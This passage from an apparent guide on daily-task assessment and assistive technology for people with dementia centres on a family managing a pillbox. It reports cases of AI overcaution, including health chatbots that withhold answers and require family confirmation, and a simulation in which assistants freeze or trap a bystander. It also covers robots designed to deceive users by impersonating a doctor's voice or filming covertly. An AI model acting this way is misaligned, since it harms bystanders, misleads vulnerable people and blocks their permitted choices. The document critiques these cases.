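Relatives can also report more difficulty than the patient does and still underestimate it. Becker, Solbrig and colleagues (2022), in *Divergence Between Informant and Self-Ratings of Activities of Daily Living Impairments*, gave a questionnaire separately to 150 people with Parkinson's disease and to someone close to each of them. Only 29.3% of pairs had the same total, and where they differed, the relative usually reported more difficulty. Among the 13 patients with dementia, agreement on most questions was no better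 than chance.

These averages are a good reason to ask mother and son separately about each step, and to have the observer focus on the steps where their answers differ. They can't be used to correct one caregiver's estimate, because the son may be in the 72% or the 17%.

### Why one observation is not enough

A therapist who visits once may see the person at an unusual moment. In Parkinson's disease, medication can control movement for a few hours (patients call this "on") and then wear off ("off"). Asking patients which period they are in only partly solves this. In *Objective Observer vs. Patient Motor State Assessments Using the PD Home Diary*, 40 patients and trained observers independently judged the patient's state every half-hour. When the observer judged it to be "off", the patient agreed only 57% of the time. Oliveira and colleagues tested only patients who could stay "on" throughout,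 so even their low scores came from people whose medication was working. Anyone who watches a person with Parkinson's fill a pillbox should write down the time of the last dose.

Tiredness can distort the record in a similar way. The tests in Ribeirão Preto took an hour on average, and a person who fails the last step may only be tired. The observer can check by starting with that step on another day. It makes sense to do one of the observations at the time the person usually does the task, which for the husband who made coffee would be first thing in the morning.

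Unfamiliar equipment can make a person seem less able than they are, which is a particular risk when a family is about to buy a device. Formal tests keep the surroundings constant so that scores are comparable, but *Activities of daily living in dementia* notes that this makes them less like real life. Someone who has used one kind of coffee pot for decades may fail with a hospital's filter and jug. Similarly, if the therapist first watches the mother use a new talking pillbox, she may make mistakes because the box is unfamiliar. It is better to watch her use her old pillbox before the new one arrives.

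Even a fair test shows only what a person can do, which may be more than she usually does. Gerontologists call disability beyond what the illness itself causes "excess disability". Nakanishi, Yamaga and Ikeya (2022), in *Gaps between Activities of Daily Living Performance and Capacity*, compared what 35 people with mild dementia who attended day centres in Japan usually did with what they could do given suitable tools and support. An occupational therapist and a care worker rated each person's usual performance first, then their capacity. There was no real difference for basic activities. For instrumental activities, the median score was 31.9 for usual performance and 25.3 for capacity, with higher scores meaning more dependence.

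Everyone in the Japanese study lived with somebody else, who may well have been doing the shopping, though the study did not test that explanation. Its measure of capacity also included support, so it does not show that people could have managed alone. *Disparity between capacity and performance in the International Classification of Functioning* found a similar gap among older adults more generally. In practice, 42.1% had moderate or severe difficulty with domestic life, but only 20.6% did when researchers assessed what they could do.

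The gap can have several causes, which call for different responses. A caregiver may have taken over the task, the kitchen may be badly lit, or the person may no longer start things unprompted. Camino and Mioshi found that people with dementia did worse at daily tasks when they were more apathetic or their carers criticised them more, and better when their carers encouraged them. However, carers may also criticise more when someone is struggling. The gap can also be harmless if the person has chosen to hand the task over, but a therapist who knew only the person's test score would try to fix it.

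### Asking what the person wants

The assessor therefore asks whether the person wants to keep, share or hand over each step. She may be sick of counting tablets even if she does it perfectly, or want to keep doing it even if she muddles the days. Losing a task can hurt whether or not she did it well. A participant in *Perceptions of Cognitive Training Games and Assessment Technologies for Dementia* warned that "if you start taking things away from people, they start to feel bad". If she finds it hard to say what she wants, it can help to ask what she enjoyed before the illness, as Wilson and colleagues did in their interviews. Her answer is a starting point, since she may not want the same things now.

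A badly chosen question can stop a person from expressing a preference. Hsu, Foster and colleagues (2025) found this in *Designing with Dynamics*, when they asked eight pairs, each a person with dementia and a relative, to help design a robot that would improve their relationship. In the first workshop, two pairs met in person and worked from the relative's diary of the previous fortnight. They then had two minutes to invent a use for a randomly chosen robot in a randomly chosen situation. A woman of 91, whom the researchers call Linda, leafed through the diary and said she did not know what it was about. Her grandson had little success jogging her memory, and the relatives ended up leading the design work.

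For the other six pairs, the researchers met one pair at a time online. They showed pictures based on the pair's own week and a video of a single robot, and several people with dementia now had a good deal to say. The researchers had changed many things at once and had not formally measured how severe anyone's dementia was, so the new format may not fully explain the difference. Still, the approach is easy to use at home. To answer "How do you feel about managing your medicines?", the mother has to remember weeks of pillboxes. She has much less to remember if the bottle is in front of her and she is asked, "Would you like to do this bit, or shall he?"

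Someone who has lost speech after a stroke may still understand that question. She can answer by pointing to picture cards of the steps or sorting them into piles for keep, share and hand over. If she can only nod, the assessor should ask both whether she wants to do a step herself and whether she wants her son to do it. If she nods to both, she has not yet expressed a preference. If a person with poor memory gives the same answer on three different days, it is probably what she wants, even if she doesn't remember her earlier answers. Actions can also express a preference, such as pushing a hand away from the bottle.

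### When the caregiver answers

Hsu and colleagues had expected the relatives to lead the conversation, and some did. In other pairs, one partner took the blame for every difficulty, the two disagreed about what the problem was, or they treated it as something to solve together. The same couple can show more than one of these patterns. Kat, 82, led the design of a robot that would answer her husband Sean's repeated questions, and he went along with parts of it. But he found the idea strange, and he was thinking about a future in which they would live apart. Kat saw the robot as a way to be interrupted less, while Sean seems to have understood that he would be talking to a machine instead of to her.

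The researchers had contributed to the imbalance. Only the relatives kept diaries, and Sean said he had never seen the one about him. The researchers then opened the discussion with the times he "woke up with confusion" and put the first question to Kat. Hsu and colleagues later suggested asking "What usually happens in the morning?" instead. An assessor can also ask the person first, allow a long silence, and tell the caregiver beforehand that he will get a turn to speak.

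Marian, 99, gave very short answers, and her son Larry did most of the talking. When she said she was 60, he corrected her. The researchers then addressed their questions to her by name. She did not want to ask a robot the time, did not trust it, and did not think it would help her to call Larry. Although she was wrong about her age, she evidently had a clear and consistent dislike of talking to a robot. The researchers say they would have missed this if they had let Larry guide the conversation.

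Marian's later agreement to a robot is less convincing. She said she did not know what would help her. A researcher then described Larry's idea of a robot that would watch her at night without her having to speak to it, and asked whether that would be okay. She said yes, but she had answered "No" when they first asked about the idea, and had softened only after Larry explained it further. She may have changed her mind or got tired of refusing. An assessor should ask her again on another day, with Larry out of the room and "no robot" as one of the choices.

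Direct questions can also reveal a disagreement. Ron, 68, had given his wife Rosanne the wrong medicine for a headache. He said he had made enough mistakes with medication that he no longer trusted his own assumptions. She said he was very capable and used his dementia to avoid doing things. They disagreed about both his ability and his willingness, and watching him look for the right packet could at least have helped an observer judge his ability.

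### What the assessment hands on

After several sessions with the pillbox, the therapist can put ability, wish and risk next to each step. For the mother, the list might read:

| Step | Ability | Wish | Risk if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the box and bottles | Alone | Keep | Low: she fills the box later |
| Read the dose on the label | Alone in the morning, with words in the evening | Keep | High: wrong dose |
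| Open the bottle | With hands, until she has an easier cap | Hand over | Low: she has to wait |
| Find the next empty compartment | With words | Keep | High: double dose on one day, none on another |
| Put in the tablets | Alone | Keep | High: wrong dose |
| Compare the full box with the list | With words | Share | High: nobody catches earlier mistakes |

A pharmacist or doctor should check the last column, because a double dose of a blood thinner is much more dangerous than a double dose of a vitamin. The risk also depends on who checks the box before she takes anything from it. If her son inspects it every Sunday, he can catch a mistake in Wednesday's compartment before it harms her, and the therapist should note his check next to the risk.

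The list contains her own wishes. If her son would rather do the final check alone, the therapist records his wish beside hers, under his name, so that the disagreement stays visible. Her score on the pillbox cannot be used to determine whether she has the legal capacity to decide the matter.

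## Agreeing whose instructions the technology follows

The therapist's list for the pillbox records that the mother wants to share the final check and her son would rather do it alone. A written list can include both wishes, but a device has to be set to one of them. If the son buys a talking pillbox, installs the app on his phone and chooses the password, his wish becomes the setting, and his mother finds out when the lid won't open. He may not have meant to settle the disagreement by setting up the device.

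Relatives sometimes want to control the technology themselves. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) describes an earlier trial in which a robot called Hector helped older people with cognitive impairments in a smart home. The older people enjoyed the robot and found it useful, while their family members wanted to set it up and control it.

Manufacturers can also make the choice before the device reaches the house. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, interviewed a man of 60 with mild cognitive impairment who had tried to change the time of a reminder. He assumed he could just press the button, but the system required confirmation from his family and would not accept the change until it had recognised a second person's face.

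### The robot as "bad guy"

Some caregivers want a device to do more than follow their settings. Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019), in *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, spent six months with dementia support groups and day centres in the United States. They sat in on weekly meetings, interviewed five social workers, and then ran workshops in which 13 family caregivers designed robots for their own homes using foam shapes and picture cards. The caregivers were aged 62 to 85, and ten looked after a spouse.

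Kenneth, as the researchers call him, cared for his wife, who had dementia, cancer and diabetes. After a long spell of stomach trouble, popsicles were the only food she enjoyed, and she wanted more than ten a day. Kenneth could not bring himself to stop her. He designed a robot that would fetch her a popsicle when she asked, but after a couple would tell her firmly that she could have no more until the next day. Kenneth could then mildly agree with the robot instead of arguing with her.

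Another caregiver, Sandra, found pills one of the hardest parts of the day because the man she looked after disliked taking them. She was already telling him that the doctor said they were important, and she wanted a robot that would say so in the doctor's voice.

Moharana and colleagues describe such a robot as both a "neutral third party" and the "bad guy". It is hard to see how the robot could be neutral when it would carry out what the caregiver had already decided.

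Kenneth's robot might still have made life better for him and his wife. Many caregivers in the study felt guilty about taking away a relative's independence, and they had learnt that correcting a person with dementia does not work, partly because the person can still feel the caregiver's frustration. A robot can refuse in an even tone, without frustration. A limit that Kenneth sets when he is calm may also be fairer than one he makes up when he is exhausted. And if the robot handles the refusals about popsicles, he and his wife might have more of the evening for each other.

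The trouble is that his wife would not know whose limit it was. If she knew it was Kenneth's, she could tell him that she has cancer, that her stomach hurts and that popsicles are the one thing she likes. He might give in, perhaps rightly, since two a day is not obviously the correct number for someone in her position. She can't have that argument with a robot, and she has no reason to have it with Kenneth because he appears to be on her side.

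Sandra's version is more deceptive, since a person with dementia might believe the doctor was in the room, and the doctor might never have approved the words. Moharana and colleagues raise this problem. They also worry that several caregivers wanted the robot to take over much of the contact with the person in the later stages of dementia so that the caregiver could rest. People with dementia still need human company at that stage.

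No person with dementia designed a robot in these workshops, and nobody tested one, so it is unknown whether Kenneth's wife would take a refusal more calmly from a robot than from him.

The robot could probably provide much of the benefit without the disguise. If the couple had talked about the rule beforehand, the robot could say, "You and Kenneth agreed on two a day. Do you want to ask him about it?" His wife would then know whose rule it was and how to challenge it. Kenneth would be spared some of the repetition, though less than with the robot he designed, because she would sometimes ask him.

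### Who may give instructions

The simplest rule is that the caregiver decides. Stegner and Mutlu, who observed or interviewed seven professional caregivers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest, recommend something close to this. Their robot would report to the caregivers and clear residents' requests with them before acting. If a resident with diabetes asked for candy, the robot would tell her that it had to check first. To explain why a robot should not do whatever residents ask, one caregiver gave the extreme example of a resident who had once said that she wanted somebody to kill her.

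Stegner and Mutlu also suggest that when a caregiver sends the robot to open a window, it should ask the resident's permission on arrival and describe what it is doing. They took the idea from the staff, who asked before they moved a resident in bed and read a temperature aloud after taking it. But the staff also asked when the resident could not opt out of the task. If the robot will open the window whatever the resident replies, "May I open the window?" is only an announcement. Announcements are useful because they avoid startling the person and keep her involved, but a family should not mistake them for consent. For example, a mother has not consented if her pillbox repeats "Shall we take our tablets now?" until she says yes.

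The rule also relies on oversight that most homes lack. In the facility, caregivers wrote down the services they provided and anything unusual, colleagues read the notes, and one caregiver expected a nurse manager to set the robot's priorities. A son at home writes the care plan, carries it out and reviews his own performance. The evidence from the facility is also limited, because Stegner and Mutlu interviewed caregivers but not residents, and the caregivers had only seen pictures of the robots.

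Under the opposite rule, the care recipient decides. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied opinions on this in a nursing home that might use a robot to remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. They interviewed 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Participants first said what mattered to them at each stage of the journey, then picked the three most important values from 14 cards.

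Everyone agreed that a resident could refuse to go, and one relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade the person before it accepted a refusal, and a therapist said staff always try at least twice. Two of the three relatives thought the robot should show some authority while staying polite. The residents were more interested in choosing what the robot did for them, such as whether it only reminded them or also walked with them.

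The agreement broke down over whether residents should walk back to their rooms alone. Some wanted to, but a caregiver objected that some of them could not judge the danger and might have an accident. "In this case, safety comes first," the caregiver said. Zhong and Schmiedel cite earlier focus groups in several countries, where older people and caregivers took a similar position, that autonomy has priority unless safety is at risk.

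That sounds reasonable, but the exception could cover almost every decision about medication, because nearly all of them affect safety a little. The risk column in the therapist's list helps here. The son has a serious safety argument if his mother refuses a blood thinner, but no real one if she refuses a vitamin.

A family could also let control pass from the older person to the caregiver over time. In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), older people with and without cognitive decline looked at storyboards about an AI agent (software that acts on someone's behalf) and discussed whom it should work for. They expected it to work for the older person at first and increasingly for the caregivers as the decline progressed. They also imagined it learning to make decisions the way the caregivers did. This is evidence that people don't see such a shift as a betrayal, at least when they imagine it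 in advance, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the shift happens.

Meng and colleagues studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used tools such as medical chatbots and health apps. Some of these tools treated all users as if they already needed others to step in. They told users to consult a relative or doctor, withheld definite answers, or sent abnormal readings to the family. Almost all the people with mild impairment objected to some of this. A 67-year-old man said he was an adult and should have his dignity. A 66-year-old woman said the protective features had become a barrier, because a task she used to finish alone now took many steps and involved other people.

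Caregivers and doctors liked the same features. None of the 11 people with severe impairment spoke to the researchers, so relatives and doctors described how they used the tools. From these descriptions, they hardly seemed to mind the features, and one relative or doctor reported that a woman "just does whatever she's told". Meng and colleagues do not interpret this as satisfaction. She may have been content, given up, or become unable to express an objection.

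Assigning control decision by decision makes more sense than moving it from mother to son at some stage of the illness. She can choose when the pillbox reminds her, which voice it uses and whether it speaks when visitors are there. The prescription determines which tablets go in, and neither she nor her son should be able to change that in the app. This leaves only a few questions to argue about, mainly what happens when she refuses an important medicine and what her son gets to know.

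### When a device serves only one of them

A device that is good at helping a son can reduce his mother's control, even if he doesn't want it to. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a computer simulation of an AI assistant, the user it helps, and a bystander who shares the space.

They measured *empowerment*, the influence that someone's actions have over future states of the world. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's actions over the next *H* steps and the state that follows, given the state now:

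E = I(actions over H steps; state after H steps | state now)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose the mother can do four different things with her pillbox, each equally likely and each with a different result. Anyone who knows what she did can tell which result followed, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If her son locks the box, she can still try all four actions, but each leaves it shut, so her empowerment over the box is zero.

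Yang and colleagues totaled the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, giving later steps slightly less weight. They did this with a trained assistant and with one that acted at random, and counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant.

The simulated world was a grid of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, earned a point for reaching it and got a new goal. The assistant could shift boxes that stood in the way. It learnt by trial and error to pursue one of two aims, either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help the user get there. Neither aim took any account of the bystander. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and the bystander lost influence in the following share of them:

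| What the assistant could do | Aim: user's empowerment | Aim: user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant hindered the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because letting it out did nothing for the user. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

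Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise, which it could effectively remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to do this because it already assumed that the bystander moved at random. More power therefore did not always make things worse, and much depended on what the assistant was trying to achieve.

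One way to fix this is to include the bystander in the assistant's aim, so the researchers also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both characters' empowerment, weighted equally. They used 110 layouts in which each character also had to pick up a key before entering its goal. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint aim increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also led the user to reach fewer goals, and so earn less reward, while the bystander reached more.

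In a family, it isn't always obvious who the user is. If a son sets up his mother's pillbox so that he can stop worrying, he is the user and she is closer to a bystander, even though the care is for her. The surest way to relieve his worry is to lock the box between doses, which would limit her control even if nobody meant her any harm. A family can also adopt the joint aim, but a device that serves both of them will probably leave him with more uncertainty than one that serves him alone, and he should know that before he agrees to it.

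The simulation can show that such a loss is possible without malice, and that a change of aim can reduce it, though with a trade-off. It can't show how often the loss happens in homes, and the 27% and 96% figures are not estimates for families. The simulated people followed fixed rules. They could not complain, bargain, lose their tempers or feel sorry for each other, which is how most families correct such problems.

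Empowerment also leaves out some of what matters about autonomy. An open cupboard full of medicine bottles gives the mother more influence over the future than a filled pillbox does, but that includes the ability to poison herself by mistake. If she is tired and asks her son to take over, her empowerment falls, even though she chose freely. Collopy would call this delegated autonomy. The weight each person should get also can't be determined mathematically. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and note that there is no correct answer to check them against.

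### Who learns about a missed dose

Information also gives the caregiver control. If the pillbox sends the son a message whenever a lid stays shut, his mother can no longer choose whether to tell him about a missed dose, and he can ring, visit, complain to the doctor or start talking about a care home.

Older people deliberately choose whom to tell about their needs. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older Americans of lower socioeconomic status who said their thinking had declined more than usual for their age. They interviewed each person three times over about three weeks, together with a friend or relative who helped. Many of the older people told neighbours about needs that they hid from their adult children. An 86-year-old woman in a power wheelchair needed help dressing every morning because she had a catheter. Her next-door neighbour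 came in to put her trousers on for her, and other friends stood in on some days. She left her front door unlocked for them and made sure her son never heard of the arrangement.

Her reasons were that her son worked full time and had three children of college age, and that she had always been independent and meant to stay that way. A motion sensor by the door, reporting to his phone, would have revealed the whole system to him within a week. He might then have offered better help, or he might have decided that she could no longer live alone, which many people in the study feared.

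Helpers also keep secrets. While a man of 64 proudly showed the researchers his phone alarms and calendar, his wife mouthed "no" at them. She later whispered that he often missed essential things. She took care of what he forgot and let him remain the person who ran the household. A shared log of missed tasks, though accurate, would have ended this arrangement.

Secrecy can still be harmful. The same people skipped meals, cancelled doctors' appointments and lived among piles of belongings they could easily have tripped over. Each helper knew only a little, so possibly nobody saw how bad things had become. Lee and colleagues suggest, but have not built, an AI agent that could notice such problems early, pass a small task to a neighbour who can help at once, and only later send a short summary to family further away. Their study also covers parents much better than adult children, because only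 one of the ten helpers was an adult child.

In *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology, Sensors, and Tracking*, Clara Berridge and Terrie Fox Wetle (2020) asked older adults and their adult children about monitoring devices. The children liked the devices more than their parents did. They underestimated how well their parents could understand the devices and how much it mattered to involve them in the decision. A son might still be right that his own mother wouldn't understand a sensor, but he should explain it to her before he concludes that.

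Caregivers' wish to know what is happening can extend to covert monitoring. One robot from workshops run by Moharana and colleagues was meant to settle arguments. It had a camera and location tracking, and its shape would blend in with the room. A recording could establish whether a man had taken his pills, but it would mean filming him in his own home with a device he was not supposed to notice.

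People who are responsible for someone's care may judge monitoring differently from people with less at stake. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who asked caregivers and medical staff about an older person who needed fall detection in the bathroom but wanted the filming to stop. The medical staff would have respected the request immediately. The caregivers thought they had to keep watching to do their job properly. Kim and colleagues then found a way to reduce the conflict, by having the robot analyse the person's joint positions without storing the pictures. The pillbox allows similar compromises. It could send the son a message on Sunday that the week went well, or send nothing unless an important dose is several hours late.

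The mother also needs to understand what the device reports, and a privacy notice rarely makes that clear. One man told Meng and colleagues that a system had warned him about recording, but he didn't know what that meant and felt uneasy. Another understood the warning and stopped saying everything he wanted to say. The wording "If you haven't opened Wednesday by noon, his phone will buzz" shows the mother what she is agreeing to, while "Your data may be shared with your care circle" would probably confuse her.

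Technology companies are another party besides the son. Fetterolf et al. (2025) note that monitoring old people at home also appeals to these companies, which stand to profit from it. The data can also concern the son himself. If the pillbox records conversations at the kitchen table, it records what he says too. All three relatives in the nursing-home study disliked the idea of a robot that knew about the resident's family.

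### The legal minimum

The law settles a few of these questions and leaves the rest to the family. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, so their decisions count in law as everyone else's do. States must give them access to any support they need to make those decisions. In supported decision-making, as lawyers call this, someone explains the options, talks through the consequences or helps the person communicate, and the person decides.

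Article 12 also requires safeguards. Support must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. It must also fit the person's circumstances, last as short a time as possible, and be reviewed regularly by an independent body or a court. The convention binds governments, not families, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. Even so, the safeguards make a good checklist for a family. For example, a son deciding how closely to monitor his mother has a conflict of interest if he sleeps better the more he monitors her. That is forgivable, but someone else should review the settings.

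In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is more specific. It starts from five principles:

- Others must assume that a person can make a decision unless someone establishes that she can't.
- Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her do so, without success.
- An unwise decision does not in itself mean that she is unable to decide.
- Anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in her best interests.
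- Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the purpose in a way that restricts her rights and freedom less.

Capacity under the Act concerns a particular decision at a particular time. To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. Retaining it briefly can be enough, so a mother who has forgotten the conversation by evening may still have made a valid decision at lunch. She may be unable to weigh the risks of stopping a blood thinner but still able to decide that she doesn't want her son to see when she opens the box. This fits with assigning control decision by decision.

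The son gets no authority from being her son or having the password. She can give him a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, but he can use it only for decisions she lacks the capacity to make.

The two texts are not fully consistent. In 2014, the UN committee that oversees the convention called on states to replace "best interests" with the best interpretation of the person's own will and preferences. The difference would matter if the mother could no longer weigh the choice and refused the blood thinner. An English decision-maker could conclude that taking it was best for her, whereas under the committee's approach the decision would depend on what she would have wanted. The English Act narrows this difference by also requiring the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

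Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act (2024) has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

These conditions make the ban narrow. It could cover a companion robot that uses an old man's failing memory to sell him the same expensive subscription repeatedly. It would probably not cover Kenneth's robot or the doctor's voice, however misleading they are, because fewer popsicles or a correctly prescribed tablet would be hard to call a significant harm. The Act also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on those who deploy them. It therefore applies mainly to the companies that make and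 supply the pillbox, and a family can comply with it while still treating the mother badly.

### A written agreement for the pillbox

The mother and son should try the device before they write anything down. In *Situated Participatory Design* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2023), nine residents of a senior living facility, aged 77 to 94, planned what a robot should do in their own rooms, then tried out the plan with a robot controlled by a hidden person. Their preferences once the robot was fetching and carrying differed significantly from their first designs. Three caregivers commented only afterwards. That order is worth copying at home because it lets the person who has to live with the device shape it before anyone else reacts.

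After a fortnight's trial, the agreement might read as follows. The mother speaks in it, and both of them sign.

> 1. I fill the box on Sunday mornings. My son and I check it together against the pharmacist's list. If we disagree about a tablet, we leave it out and ring the pharmacist before the next dose is due.
> 2. I can change the time, voice and volume of the reminders without asking anyone. We turn on the lock only if we both agree.
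> 3. The box reminds me twice and then stops. If I ask who set a reminder, it tells me.
> 4. If I don't want a tablet, I press "not today". My son may ask me why. Nobody hides tablets in my food or pretends the doctor is speaking.
> 5. For the blood thinner only, the box sends my son a message if I press "not today" or if the lid is still shut at the time the pharmacist has written here. He rings me before he rings anyone else. If we can't sort it out, we ask the pharmacist or the doctor that day.
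> 6. My son sees nothing else from the box. It has no camera and records no conversations. I can see every message it sends him. We have turned off data sharing with the company wherever the settings allow.
> 7. We talk about this again in one month, then every three months, and after any hospital stay or change of medicine. I speak first. My friend from next door sits with us. The messages in point 5 stop after each talk unless I agree to them again.
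> 8. I can stop using the box. My son can stop answering its messages, but he has to tell me first so we can find someone else.

The "not today" button lets her tell her son that she has refused a tablet, so he doesn't have to guess why the lid is still shut. The list in point 6 is deliberately short because adding a kind of message later is easier than persuading a worried son to give one up.

Point 8 protects him. He gave up a locked box and a full record, and he may not be able to sleep while he is responsible for doses he can't see. Caregivers are entitled to refuse as well. If he refuses, the mother will need a visiting nurse, a neighbour or a simpler prescription, and she may decide she would rather let him see a bit more.

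The hardest case is when she objects to a message she has forgotten agreeing to. Her son can show her the page with her signature and explain again why the blood thinner is on it. Often that will be enough. If she understands and still says no, she has changed her mind, which she is free to do, and he should turn the messages off and tell the pharmacist. If she can't follow the explanation, even in simpler words and at a better time of day, her earlier signature is good evidence of what she wanted. Her present distress still matters, and he might be able to reduce it by ringing her at noon himself, without mentioning the box.

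## Choosing how much help to give at each step

Under the agreement, the pillbox reminds the mother twice and then stops, but she and her son have not settled what a reminder should contain. If she pauses at Wednesday with a tablet in her hand, "Take your time" and "Put that one under Wednesday" each count as one reminder, but the first leaves her much more to work out for herself. Occupational therapists have an ordered scale to distinguish such prompts, and engineers have tried to build robots that choose from it.

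### Nine levels of assistance

The scale is part of the Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills (PASS), a test by Joan Rogers and Margo Holm in which a therapist watches someone do everyday tasks. The University of Pittsburgh, where they developed it, lists 26 core tasks, including 14 instrumental activities that mainly require thinking. Therapists rate independence, safety and the adequacy of the result on separate four-point scales, according to RehabMeasures' *Performance Assessment of Self-Care Skills*. Separate ratings are useful because a person can fill a pillbox without help and still fill it wrongly.

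When the person gets stuck, the therapist looks for the lowest of nine levels of assistance that gets her going again. For the pillbox, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Kind of help | At the pillbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encouragement | "You're doing well, keep going." |
| 2 | Hint that doesn't say what to do | "What comes next?" |
| 3 | Instruction | "Put one white tablet under Wednesday." |
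| 4 | Gesture | Point to Wednesday's compartment |
| 5 | Rearranging the task or the surroundings | Close every lid except Wednesday's |
| 6 | Demonstration | Put a tablet in, take it out again and let her do it |
| 7 | Physical guidance | Steer her hand towards Wednesday |
| 8 | Physical support | Hold up her forearm while she drops the tablet in |
| 9 | Total assistance | Put the tablet in for her |

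Rogers and Holm tell therapists to give help only when the person needs it to make progress or to stay safe, since each higher level of help moves some responsibility from the person to the helper.

The levels rank help by how much the helper does, so a higher level may not work better. Boyd, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Using simple technology to prompt multistep tasks in the home*, showed prompts on a touchscreen to nine people with mild to moderate dementia, each with a partner or relative. Written and spoken prompts each worked better than pictures or video for a task with a card and an envelope, but not for using a CD player. A video is a kind of demonstration, so a helper who moves up from an instruction to a demonstration may sometimes give less useful help. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts* reports a similar finding. In one of its three experiments with people who had dementia,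 the most effective tablet prompts all included a spoken instruction, whatever picture went with it.

Going up one level at a time can also waste effort. For the bottle that the mother can't open, the sensible help is an easier cap, which is already level 5.

Boger, Craig and Mihailidis (2013), in *Examining the impact of familiarity on faucet usability for older adults*, used a shorter scale. They watched 27 residents of a Toronto care home wash their hands 1,309 times in all, using five kinds of tap, and sorted the helper's behaviour into seven types. The helper could give no help, name the step ("Can you turn on the water?"), explain how to do it ("Try pulling the lever toward you"), point to or touch the handle while speaking, demonstrate the tap, move the resident's hand with her own, or turn on the water herself.

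This scale has no level for encouragement or a vague hint. Its mildest help names the step, so a mother who needs only "keep going" would be rated the same as one who needs to hear "Wednesday next". But it separates naming a step from explaining it, while the PASS treats both as instruction. This distinction matters for the mother, who knows how to put a tablet in a compartment and only loses track of the day.

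Neither scale is easy to apply consistently. Two raters scored a sample of the tap videos, and Boger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters' agreement was 0.90 on the residents' errors but only 0.65 on the type of help, even though they could watch the recording. Family caregivers reporting from memory what level of help they gave will probably be less reliable.

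The tap scale also has no equivalent of level 5, though the study shows why that level matters. Boger and colleagues report odds that imply residents with moderate dementia needed help to turn on the water in about 15% of trials with a two-lever tap and about 44% with an unfamiliar plastic wand. The residents had two-lever taps in their own bathrooms, so recent practice may explain part of the difference, but the familiar tap still meant that many of them didn't need a prompt.

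Residents with moderate dementia made more errors with some taps than those with severe dementia. Boger and colleagues explain this partly by the heavier help that the severe group received, because a resident has little chance to make an error while a helper is moving their hand. A family that counts pillbox errors could therefore see fewer of them because it is helping too much, and mistake this for progress.

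### Starting low or starting high

A helper can move through the levels in either direction. *Least-to-most prompting* starts with the mildest prompt and adds more help only if the person doesn't respond. Hanniffy and Kelly (2025), in *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, taught this order to staff at a respite centre for people with dementia. The helper first speaks, then speaks and points, then demonstrates, and finally guides the person physically, waiting three seconds before each increase. Three seconds is very little time for a woman who might find Wednesday if given ten, but a helper can lengthen the wait without changing the order.

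*Most-to-least prompting* starts with enough help to make success almost certain. The helper first guides the person's hand through the step, later only demonstrates it, then only points, and eventually gives no help. Behavioural therapists call this gradual withdrawal "fading".

According to Hanniffy and Kelly, most-to-least suits a skill the person lacks, and least-to-most suits one they have but aren't using. The mother may need both in one sitting. She has filled pillboxes for years, so her son should start with the least help when she stops at Wednesday. But she has never used a box with a "not today" button, so he might begin by pressing it with her.

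Starting with little help leaves room for mistakes, which may do more harm when memory is poor. Suppose the mother puts Wednesday's tablet under Tuesday. Her son asks whether she is sure, she moves it to Thursday, and then he points to Wednesday. Someone with a good memory would remember that Tuesday and Thursday were wrong. The mother may forget the corrections but keep some trace of the movements, in which case she has practised two wrong moves and one right one.

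This is the reasoning behind *errorless learning*, in which a teacher prevents mistakes as far as possible while someone learns. *Designing Serious Computer Games for People With Moderate and Advanced Dementia* sets out the argument and notes that researchers still dispute it. *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory* describes some supporting laboratory evidence, a study in which people with severe memory impairment learnt word lists better when they could not make errors. Hanniffy and Kelly instead favour the view that the effort of finding the next step helps people with dementia learn.

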